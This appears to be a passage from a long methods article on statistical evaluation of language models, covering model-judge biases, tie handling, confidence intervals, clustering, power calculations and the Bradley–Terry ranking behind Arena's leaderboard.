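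The three models are old, but it is still worth checking newer judges for the same mistakes. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 cases and picked the longer answer in 248 of them. Swapping the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama by about two points each. The models' choices were also sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A), at a rate of 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini.

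A fairer test would separate examples on which people agree from those on which they don't. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) did this for text classification in 14 studies. It counted a text as clear if two people agreed about it, then compared each model's answer with a third person's. Models agreed with the third person much less often on texts the first two people had disagreed about, and they also disagreed more with each other on those texts. Much of the disagreement between people and models therefore seems to come from ambiguous texts. Cases where people agree with each other but the model doesn't are more worrying.

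Agreement figures can also make a model judge look better than it is. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) had people rate conversations with a system that adapts its answers to the user's knowledge. Average agreement (AC2) was 0.72 between people and 0.79 between a model judge and the combined human score. The combined score varies less than one person's rating, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model agrees with a person better than another person would.

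#### Judges that prefer their own answers

A model judge can be consistent and still favour one competitor. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average.

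OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest bias, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 89.5% of comparisons, while the other judges' rankings imply a win rate of about 48%. A study that used GPT-5.6 Sol as its only judge would have reported that it beat its competitors easily, although the other judges considered it about average.

Some remedies did little to reduce the bias. Naming the models lowered it by only 0.09 places, and removing the scoring criteria left it at 1.26 places on a smaller set of questions. The bias also appeared in 200 simulated patient consultations, at between 0.53 and 0.62 places whether the judges saw two messages or eight. Ansari and colleagues think judges may respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning.

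They had not yet finished comparing the judges' verdicts with doctors', so a judge may sometimes have preferred its own answer because it was better. But if the eight judges disagree this much about the same answers, they can't all be good substitutes for the same doctors.

#### Using people and model judges together

The best argument for model judges is that they can cover far more material than human annotators. Jahan and colleagues price GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, so putting a 100,000-token novel through the model once costs 50 cents, while an annotator would need five hours.

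An evaluation can combine model and human judgments by having the model judge every example and people judge a random sample. Suppose the model gives the new system a win rate of 58% across 2,000 examples. On the 300 that people also judged, the win rate is 60% according to the model and 53% according to people. The model's figure is seven points too high on these shared examples, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 51%. The 1,700 examples without human votes improve this estimate most if the model and the annotators usually agree on individual examples.

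Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families and reporting each judge's results separately. If possible, none of the judges should come from a company whose model is being compared, because judges favoured the two answers from their own family by 1.27 places on average. That figure includes each judge's preference for its own answer, so it doesn't prove that judges also favour their sister models. Using outside judges avoids both possible biases.

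Disagreement between model judges can also show where human votes are most useful. If three judges disagree about an answer, people may well disagree too, and researchers will learn more from several annotators who can choose a tie than from one forced choice. But researchers also need people to check some of the cases where all the judges agree, since models can share a bias towards long answers.

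Using a human sample to correct a model judge works only if the annotators' judgments are accurate. If the annotators miss an error that the model judge catches, such as a wrong passport fee, the correction will push the judge's right verdict towards a wrong one.

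## Win rates, ties and confidence intervals

Researchers compute a win rate from annotators' votes, and the rule they choose for ties can change it by more than 16 points.

### Three win rates from the same votes

Llama 2-Chat's results against ChatGPT (36% wins, 31.5% ties and 32.5% losses) give three different win rates:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate | Score of two equal models |
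| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count only wins, keep ties in the total | 36 / 100 | 36% | 34.25% |
| Count a tie as half a win | (36 + 15.75) / 100 | 51.75% | 50% |
| Drop ties | 36 / 68.5 | 52.6% | 50% |

A wins-only rate of 36% is slightly above the 34.25% that two equal models would each score, but it looks like a heavy defeat to a reader who forgets the last column.

The same model leads whether ties are counted as half a win or dropped, but the two win rates can differ widely. If a model wins 7 comparisons, ties 90 and loses 3, its win rate is 52% with ties counted as half and 70% with ties dropped. Both are correct, but a reader who sees only "70%" can't tell that annotators usually saw no difference. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately lets readers calculate either rate.

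### Averaging the votes or taking the majority

Averaging all the votes can produce a different winner from taking the majority vote on each example. Suppose three annotators judge 100 examples. Model A wins 60 of them by two votes to one, and model B wins the other 40 by three votes to none. A's win rate is 60% by majority vote but 40% by averaging, because A received only 120 of the 300 votes.

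Such a reversal requires an unusual pattern of votes. More often, the majority rule enlarges a lead. If each of three annotators independently prefers A 55% of the time on every example, the majority will prefer A on about 57.5% of examples.

The average vote estimates how often a randomly chosen annotator would prefer A, which is usually what a company with many different users wants to know. The majority vote is more useful when most disagreements come from mistakes.

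### From scores to an interval

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate confidence intervals for language model evaluations. It treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, hypothetical population of questions. The interval shows how far the test result might be from the result for the whole population.

For Llama 2-Chat, with ties as half, the calculation has four steps:

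1. Give each prompt a score of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average is 0.5175.
2. Calculate the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from 0.5175. It is 0.36 × 0.4825² + 0.315 × 0.0175² + 0.325 × 0.5175², or about 0.171.
3. Find the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one. The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of *n* scores has a variance of 0.171 × *n*. Dividing the sum by *n* to get the average divides its variance by *n*², which leaves 0.171 / *n*. With 4,173 prompts, the standard error is √(0.171 / 4,173), or 0.0064.
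4. Multiply by 1.96. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent scores roughly follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

The result is 51.75%, with an interval of 50.5% to 53.0%. This assumes that each prompt counts as one win, tie or loss. Touvron and colleagues collected three votes per prompt but don't explain how they combined them.

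A common shortcut is the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the win rate, but it is correct only if every score is 0 or 1. Here it would give a margin of 1.5 points, which is too wide because ties lie close to the average and reduce the variance. Miller found that the Llama 3 report made this mistake with fractional scores in its automatic tests.

With ties dropped, about 2,859 prompts remain and the result is 52.6% plus or minus 1.8 points. The interval is wider, but the win rate is further from 50%, so the lead is about 2.7 standard errors under either rule. The choice of rule therefore affects the size of the lead much more than the strength of the evidence for it.

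### Wilson, Bayesian and bootstrap intervals

The simple interval can fail in small samples. In the LongReward study, the trained model won seven of the 50 comparisons on logic and tied the rest. If the ties are dropped, its win rate is 100% and the variance is zero, so the simple interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though seven wins can't establish that the model never loses.

The Wilson interval avoids this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for win rates because it is more reliable near 0% and 100%. With *z* = 1.96, its ends are

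(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For seven wins out of seven, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 65% to 100%. The formula pulls the centre of the interval towards 50%, strongly in a small sample and hardly at all in a large one. With 588 examples and a win rate of 50%, the simple and Wilson margins are both 4.0 points.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied to Miller's article in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem). They simulated tests with a known true success rate and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, simple 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals did much better.

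A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which win rates are plausible and updates it with the data. If all win rates are equally plausible at the start, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + wins and 1 + losses, which also gives the probability that one model is better. The DEEPRUBRIC agent had 12 wins and 8 losses, excluding ties, so the probability that its true win rate is above 50% is about 81%, which is weak evidence in its favour.

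The simulations included true success rates close to 0% and 100%, where the simple interval performs worst. Bowyer and colleagues' criticism matters little for a win rate near 50% with several hundred independent examples, but it is well worth acting on with the 30 or 50 examples common in studies of long texts.

A bootstrap interval needs no formula. A program randomly draws examples from the study, with replacement, until it has a new sample of the same size, then calculates the win rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of these win rates. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average, but it is useful for more complicated statistics, such as the squared win rates that Smith and colleagues calculated for conversations, or the scores in a ranking of many models. However, a bootstrap can't make up for a small sample, and Bowyer and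 colleagues found that its intervals were also too narrow.

### Three votes on one example

All these methods assume independent outcomes, which three votes on the same pair of answers are not.

We can estimate the size of the effect by assuming again that Xiong and colleagues split their 2,352 examples evenly among the four baselines, which gives 588 examples and 1,764 votes for each. We also assume no ties and a win rate near 50%.

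If any two votes on the same example have correlation ρ, the variance of the sum of three votes is 1 + 2ρ times what it would be for independent votes, because the covariances between votes add to their individual variances. For *m* votes per example, the multiplier is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect.

| Correlation within an example | Variance multiplied by | Margin of error | Worth how many independent votes |
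| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 1 | ±2.3 points | 1,764 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | ±3.1 points | 980 |
| 1 (votes always coincide) | 3 | ±4.0 points | 588 |

The correlation depends on how often annotators agree. When the votes are evenly split between the models, a correlation of 0.4 means two annotators agree on 70% of examples and all three agree on 55%. A reader who knew the agreement rate for Llama 2 Long could therefore have estimated how wide its intervals should be.

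Researchers who have the individual votes don't need to estimate the correlation. They can average the votes on each example and calculate the standard error from those averages, with *n* as the number of examples. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) did this in a study where people chose between a model's imitation of a user and the real user's response. The study had 600 votes per model and dataset but only 100 target users. With a win rate near 50%, 600 independent votes would give a margin of error of 4 points, and 100 independent outcomes would give almost 10. The right margin lies between the two, and researchers can calculate it from the 100 users' averages.

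Collecting more votes per example has a limited benefit. Miller gives an example in which questions vary evenly from very hard to very easy. Scoring two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and scoring four reduces it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the questions still differ in difficulty. The same arithmetic applies to annotators' votes when the correlation between votes on the same example is one-third.

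A study that collects 1,764 votes estimates the win rate more precisely with one vote on each of 1,764 examples (±2.3 points) than with three votes on each of 588 (±3.1). For long inputs, this need not increase the reading time, since every annotator has to read the text either way. But measuring agreement between annotators requires at least two votes on the same example, so a reasonable compromise is to collect one vote on most examples and three on a random subset.

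### Shared texts and repeat annotators

Examples can also be correlated, such as several questions about the same novel. Suppose a study has ten questions about each of ten novels, and the correlation between outcomes for the same novel is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 100 questions give about as much precision as 36 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 points to 16.

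The standard remedy is a clustered standard error, where a cluster is a group of related examples. Miller gives the formula

SE² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores of two different examples in the same cluster, *s̄* is the overall average, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If examples from the same novel tend to go the same way, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

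On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, with about three questions per passage, it raised the standard error by only 10%.

Clustering matters only when several votes share a prompt or document. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) allowed for correlation between votes on the same prompt in Chatbot Arena and found practically no effect, since visitors rarely enter the same prompt. Clustering can matter much more in a study with a few long documents, where many votes share each document.

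Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect on real evaluation results, using automatic scores rather than human votes. One test used mathematics problems made by changing the details in a set of templates. The model's score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template tests contained the true score only 51% of the time.

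The simple formula predicted that the spread would grow by a factor of 2.8, but on held-out problems it grew by a factor of 3.5. The two figures differed because the test with one problem per template used a large share of the available templates, which made its scores unusually stable. When Qiu accounted for this, the prediction was almost exact.

Clustered methods are unreliable when there are only a few clusters. Qiu also drew sets of 40 programming tasks from a small number of software projects and used a bootstrap that resampled whole projects. With two projects, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because every resample drew the same project. A study of two novels has the same problem, because two novels are too few to estimate how much novels differ.

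Qiu takes the correlation from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With this correction, between 93% and 98% of intervals contained the true score. Researchers running human studies could do the same if earlier studies published individual votes and the source of each example.

Judgments also cluster by annotator, because the same person may favour short answers in every example. Suppose annotators' leanings towards one model typically differ by 5 points. In a study with three annotators, these leanings alone produce a margin of error of ±5.7 points, however many examples each person judges. With 60 annotators, the margin is ±1.3 points.

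A bootstrap can resample annotators as well as examples, but three annotators are too few for this to work well. Reporting each annotator's win rate separately is more informative. If the three rates are 48%, 51% and 71%, the reader can see that one annotator produced most of the lead.

### How many examples a study needs

The power of a study is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size. For a win rate of 50% + δ, Lee gives the number of independent votes needed as

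*n* = (1.96 + *z*)² / 4δ²,

where 1.96 is for the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and *z* is 0.84 for 80% power. To distinguish 55% from 50%, δ is 0.05 and *n* is 2.8² / 0.01, or about 784.

| True win rate | Independent examples for 80% power |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52.5% | 3,136 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Halving the win rate's distance from 50% quadruples the number of examples needed. These counts exclude ties, so if annotators declared ties as often as in Meta's comparison, a study would need about 1,145 examples in total to detect a 55% win rate. With three votes per example and a correlation of 0.4 between votes on the same example, it would need only about 470 examples with a clear winner, but 1,411 votes.

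Small differences between models are common enough that the number of votes needed to detect them is a practical problem. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 non-tie votes. In six of the pairs, the win rate was between 40% and 60%. The median difference in those six would take 506 votes to detect with 90% power.

Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 votes in a pilot study and using the result to plan the full one. In his example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56%, which implies that the full study needs 731 votes for 90% power. But 50 votes have a margin of error of 14 points, so the true rate could be below 50%, or it could be 70%, which would take only 66 votes to detect. For close models, a pilot can mostly show that the difference isn't huge. It is safer to decide what difference would matter in practice and plan the study to detect it.

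*SFT-TA* (2025), a study of AI agents that identify themes in texts, misapplied a power calculation. It found that 100 comparisons could reliably distinguish a true win rate of 70% from 50%, and therefore accepted an improvement as reliable only if the observed win rate exceeded 70%. But a system with a true win rate of exactly 70% will score above 70% only about half the time. With 100 comparisons, an observed rate of 60% is already about two standard errors above 50%.

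Researchers can also choose prompts on which models differ more. Lee found that the variance in win rates between prompts was about 1.5 times as high in Chatbot Arena as on MT-bench, which has a fixed set of questions. Researchers can therefore detect a difference with fewer votes by using a curated set, but it may not be the difference that ordinary users would notice.

### Several baselines and several tests

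Each test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equal models. With four baselines and independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Testing applications, languages or criteria separately raises it further.

*SFT-TA* corrected for multiple testing with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sets a separate threshold for each *p*-value. A *p*-value is the chance of a result at least as far from 50% as the observed one if the models were equal. With four tests, the method compares the *p*-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stops at the first one that is not below its threshold. If the *p*-values were 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, three would be below 0.05, but only the first result would be significant after correction, because 0.020 is above 0.05/3.

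A simple way to adjust intervals for four baselines is to use 98.75% intervals instead of 95% ones. For 588 independent outcomes, this increases the margin of error from 4.0 to 5.2 points. A study that named one baseline in advance as its main comparison can reasonably keep the 95% interval for that comparison and treat the others as secondary.

Comparing two models' win rates against the same baseline requires a confidence interval for the difference between them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Chatbot Arena treats models with overlapping intervals as statistically indistinguishable. This rule can miss real differences. If two models score 52% and 57%, each plus or minus 3 points, their intervals overlap. But if the results are independent, the margin of error for the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the five-point lead is statistically significant.

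If both models answered the same prompts, researchers can get a narrower interval by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and calculating the interval from the differences. A difficult prompt often lowers both models' scores, and subtracting removes that shared effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the margin in this example falls to 3 points. Miller recommends this method whenever the individual scores are available, as it requires no extra data.

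### When an interval includes 50%

If the confidence interval for a win rate includes 50%, the study has shown neither that one model is better nor that the two are equally good. A study with ten examples would almost always produce such an interval.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant in multi-turn conversations with simulated users. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and another had learned from real users' messages. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, plus or minus 4.2 points. The assistant trained with the model that had learned from real messages won 58.1%, plus or minus 3.8 points.

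Suh and colleagues correctly call the first result "statistically indistinguishable" from no improvement. They also make the stronger claim that the gains from role-play training fail to carry over to people. But the interval runs from 46.4% to 54.8%, so that training could have produced more than half of the gain that the better method achieved. Their main conclusion is safer because they compared the two trained assistants directly, and the one with realistic training had a win rate of 57.3%, plus or minus 3.8 percentage points.

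To show that two models are roughly equal, researchers need an equivalence margin, a difference they consider too small to matter. They have to choose it before they see the results. With a margin of 5 points, they can claim equivalence if the whole interval lies between 45% and 55%. (The usual formal test uses a 90% interval, so requiring this of a 95% interval is slightly stricter.)

By that standard, the role-play result would barely count as equivalence, and with a margin of 3 points it would not. Evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that gives the answer they prefer.

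Llama 2-Chat's interval of 50.5% to 53.0% against ChatGPT excludes 50%, so its lead is statistically significant. The interval also lies well inside 45% to 55%, so the lead is small enough to ignore by a five-point standard. Touvron and colleagues describe the two models as "on par", which fits the result better than claiming a win would.

Showing that two models perform about equally well takes more data than many researchers expect. If the models are exactly equal, a study needs about 1,050 independent examples for an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval for the win rate falls entirely between 45% and 55%.

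Researchers often only need to show that a new model is not much worse than a baseline, which is probably what most people mean by "competitive". For this, only the lower end of the confidence interval matters. Xiong and colleagues could have called Llama 2 Long competitive with any baseline against which the lower end of its interval was above 45%. With a margin of error of 3.1 points, this would have required a win rate above 48.1%, and readers could have checked the claim.

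### A borderline result

The memory system G-Long won 64% of comparisons with LD-Agent but only 52% and 54% with the other two systems, on 50 examples each. Choi and colleagues pooled the results and tested whether the average differed from 50% (*p* = 0.058).

They don't report what counted as one observation in this test, which could change the answer completely. The pooled win rate is 56.7%. The table shows the *p*-value it would give with different units:

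| Unit | Number | Approximate *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single votes, treated as independent | 450 | 0.005 |
| Examples, each counted as a win or a loss | 150 | 0.10 |
| Win rates against the three baselines | 3 | 0.21 |

None of these gives 0.058. A test on the average of the three votes for each example would give that value if the correlation between those votes was about 0.6. That would be a sensible test, although it would still ignore that the same three people judged every example.

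Choi and colleagues blame the small sample for the result just missing the 0.05 threshold, and argue that the consistent trend and the large lead over LD-Agent support G-Long's superiority. The threshold is arbitrary, and a p-value of 0.058 is almost as strong evidence as 0.049. But blaming the sample size assumes that the advantage is real, which is what the test was meant to check. The consistent trend is also weak evidence, because G-Long would come out ahead in all three comparisons about one time in eight even if it were no better than any of its rivals.

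Pooling also hides how much the results differ between baselines. If each example counts as one outcome, the Wilson interval for G-Long's win rate is 50% to 76% against LD-Agent, 39% to 65% against MemoryBank and 40% to 67% against the model that received the full history. The first interval is some evidence that G-Long beats LD-Agent, but that evidence would not hold up after correcting for three comparisons. The other two intervals are consistent with either a clear win or a clear loss.

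If G-Long's true win rate against that last model is 54%, a study would need about 1,225 examples to have 80% power to detect the difference from 50%. Each example took 15 to 20 minutes, so each annotator who judged them all would need 306 to 408 hours.

### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval estimates how much a win rate would vary if researchers repeated the study with new prompts drawn in the same way. It doesn't account for bias in how they chose the prompts. Meta's prompts weren't a random sample of what people ask chatbots, and Touvron and colleagues warn that their 4,000 prompts don't cover real use and that other prompts or instructions could give different results. If the prompts favour one model, adding more of the same kind only narrows the interval around a misleading win rate.

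A study can estimate the preferences of annotators in one age group very precisely and still identify the wrong model as the winner for another age group, as HUMAINE showed.

A choice that affects every comparison, such as a system prompt or the wording of the question, can correlate all the votes, as if the whole study were one cluster. Lee calculated that detecting a win rate of 55% with 90% power takes 1,051 votes if the votes are independent, but that no number of votes is enough if every pair has a correlation of only 0.001. A shared influence that typically shifts the win rate by 1.6 points would produce that correlation.

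Researchers can measure such influences only by changing the conditions and rerunning part of the comparison. Doubling the number of prompts would have reduced Llama 2-Chat's margin of error only from 1.25 points to 0.9, while its share of wins rose by eight points when ChatGPT had no system prompt.

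## From comparisons with one baseline to a ranking of many models

Win rates against different baselines can't be used to rank models. If a rival of Cohere reported a 60% win rate for its model against a different baseline, readers couldn't tell from that alone whether the model was better than Command A.

The most direct way to rank models is to compare every pair, but 20 models make 190 pairs. The alternative is to compare models through shared opponents. GPT-4.5 narrowly beat Command A, and Command A clearly beat Llama 3.3 70B, so GPT-4.5 would probably beat Llama too. This kind of inference usually works, but it can fail because people's preferences may not be transitive.

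### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Suppose equal numbers of users want three different things from a chat model:

| Users who want | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Short answers | B | C | A |
| A friendly tone | C | A | B |

Of three equally sized groups of users, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every user has a consistent order of preference, yet each model beats one rival with 67% of the votes and loses to the other by the same margin, so no model is best.

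Early data from Chatbot Arena, the public voting site now called Arena, contain a small cycle. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives win rates for 12 models. Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral with a win rate of 52%, Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 Turbo with 51%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 2.1 with 51%. These pairs had between 351 and 869 votes, with margins of error of three to five points, so the three models may have been equal. The cycle shows that a table of win rates may not fit any single order, but I would not treat it as evidence that real preferences form cycles.

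### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

The usual way to rank many models is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one score. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B)).

Leaderboards usually convert these scores to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. They multiply each score by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and add a constant so that the numbers are easy to read. The formula then becomes

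P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400)),

where *R* is a model's rating. The constant cancels out, so a rating of 1,500 means nothing by itself. Only gaps matter:

| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher model |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 15 | 52.2% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

In early September 2026, the first-place model on Arena led the second by 2 points and the tenth by 15, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site. With a 15-point lead, the first-place model would be expected to win about 52 of 100 comparisons with the tenth.

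The model's main assumption is that odds multiply along a chain of opponents. In Chiang and colleagues' data, GPT-4 Turbo beat an older GPT-4 with 68% of the votes, or odds of 2.1 to 1, and the older GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo with 59%, or 1.4 to 1. Multiplying the unrounded odds gives about 3.1 to 1, so GPT-4 Turbo should get 75% of the votes against GPT-3.5 Turbo. It got 77% of 1,991 votes. If three chat models formed a true cycle, each beating the next, no set of scores could fit all three results, and the fitted scores would be a compromise.

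A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena originally used the Elo method from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game, so the latest games count most. That makes sense for a chess player who improves, but it makes less sense for a fixed version of a chat model. Chiang and colleagues explain that Arena changed to Bradley–Terry scores because these are better for statistical estimation, though people still call them Elo ratings.

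### Adding ties

The basic model has no place for ties. A leaderboard can count each tie as half a win, or it can use the extension that the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970. If *a* and *b* are the two models' strengths, with *a* = 10^(*R*A/400) and *b* = 10^(*R*B/400), Davidson's model gives

- P(A wins) = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *ν*√(*ab*))
- P(tie) = *ν*√(*ab*) / (*a* + *b* + *ν*√(*ab*)).

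The number *ν* measures how readily people declare a tie. At *ν* = 0 there are no ties and the formula is Bradley–Terry again.

In Davidson's model, Llama 2-Chat's 36% wins, 31.5% ties and 32.5% losses against ChatGPT give *ν* = 0.315 / √(0.36 × 0.325), or about 0.92, and a lead of 18 points. If the gap were 400 points and *ν* stayed the same, only 21% of comparisons would be ties. A tie is therefore evidence that two chat models are close, and dropping ties discards that evidence. HUMAINE's weighted ranking used a statistical model of this kind.

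### How Arena collects its votes

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Arena in 2023. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a visitor sees answers from two anonymous models and can vote immediately or keep chatting with both first. Visitors can also choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and discards any votes cast once the names are known.

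The voters write the questions, so developers can't prepare for a fixed set. But most conversations are short. In Chiang and colleagues' data from January 2024, the average conversation had 1.3 turns and the average prompt was 95 tokens, or about 70 words.

By 22 November 2026, Arena's main text ranking had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). The table uses the intervals and vote counts that IT之家 reported for that week, and its last column applies the Elo formula.

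| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52.3% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 53.0% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 53.4% |
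| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 | 53.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is several versions older than Claude Fable 5.2 but has the same score. On Arena's web-development ranking, Fable 5.2 came first and Opus 4.6 was not in the top ten. The scores there implied that the first-place model would beat the tenth-place model 61% of the time, compared with 54% in the text ranking. Everyday chat questions are probably now too easy to show much of the difference between strong models.

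### How certain the scores and ranks are

Only 4,262 of the nine million votes involved the leader, so the total is a poor guide to the precision of the leader's rating. With 4,262 votes, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points of win rate. Near an even split, each percentage point corresponds to about seven Elo points, so the margin is about 10 Elo points, which matches the reported interval. The same rough calculation gives 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6. The reported figure is 3 because the full calculation also accounts for uneven matches and uncertainty about the opponents.

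Chiang and colleagues tried computing these intervals with a bootstrap and with a "sandwich" standard error, which remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is only an approximation. They chose the sandwich because its intervals were narrower in large samples. It measures the uncertainty in the best-fitting scores but doesn't correct a wrong model, so those scores could still misrepresent a cycle.

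The interval for a model's rank is calculated from the score intervals of all the models. Under the paper's rule, a model's rank is 1 plus the number of rivals whose entire interval lies above its own. Arena now shows a plain rank, with no ties, next to a "rank spread" from the best to the worst position the intervals allow. Based on the rounded intervals above, Gemini 4 Neon, in third place, could be anywhere from first to at least tenth.

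A ranking for a narrow subject can be much less certain. In one category on LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the leader had 377 votes, an interval of ±33 points and a rank spread of 1 to 23. More votes don't guarantee a clear winner. Arena's category for software and IT services had over three million votes in November 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon led it by one point, an expected win rate of 50.1% (Arena, 2026).

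### Adjusting for length and formatting

Leaderboards can also try to remove the influence of style. They add measured differences between the two answers to the model, so that the log-odds of a win become

*s*A − *s*B + *γ* × (style of A − style of B).

The program estimates the style effect *γ* and the scores together from all the votes. If A leads B by 15 points but its longer answers give it a 20-point advantage, B leads by 5 points after the adjustment.

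*SEAL Showdown* (2025) shows how large these effects can be. It ranks models from comparisons inside the chat application of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred answers with richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought.

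The table shows how four models' ranks changed with each adjustment:

| Model | None | Length | Formatting | Loading time | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

Which model ranks first depends on the choice of adjustment, but an adjusted score isn't necessarily fairer. Some long answers win because they contain more useful information, and adjusting for length can't separate this from padding. Adjusting for loading time is even more doubtful. Some models are slow because they reason before answering, so this adjustment may also remove part of the benefit of reasoning.

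Style effects also depend on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena found in August 2025 that they differed between search and ordinary chat, and it returned its search ranking to unadjusted scores while it studied the difference. Leaderboards should publish both adjusted and unadjusted scores, because a reader who likes long answers has no reason to want them marked down.

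### Long queries and long conversations

Arena has offered separate categories for longer queries and multi-turn conversations since 2024. It defined a longer query as a prompt of at least 500 tokens, about one page of text, and a multi-turn conversation as one with at least two turns. A high rank for longer queries is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle a prompt as long as a novel, and a high multi-turn rank may mostly reflect how well a model answers follow-up questions.

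Arena also lets people chat with one model of their choice. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of these sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May it added the votes to its rankings. These comparisons come with an existing conversation, and the prompts tend to be longer and harder.

Arena found two new biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. The second bias may arise because people prefer a familiar style or because models work better with replies like their own. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry model. Studies with fixed chat histories could do the same if they recorded which model wrote each history, which Meta's study could have done.

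### Private tests and unequal treatment

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), the best-known criticism of Arena, found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. With 4,000 votes per version, each score has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the highest of 27 equally good versions would score about 11 points too high on average. In the November ranking, 11 points would lift Claude Fable 5.2 from seventh place to third.

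Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Companies can train on the conversations they receive and so learn what Arena's visitors like.

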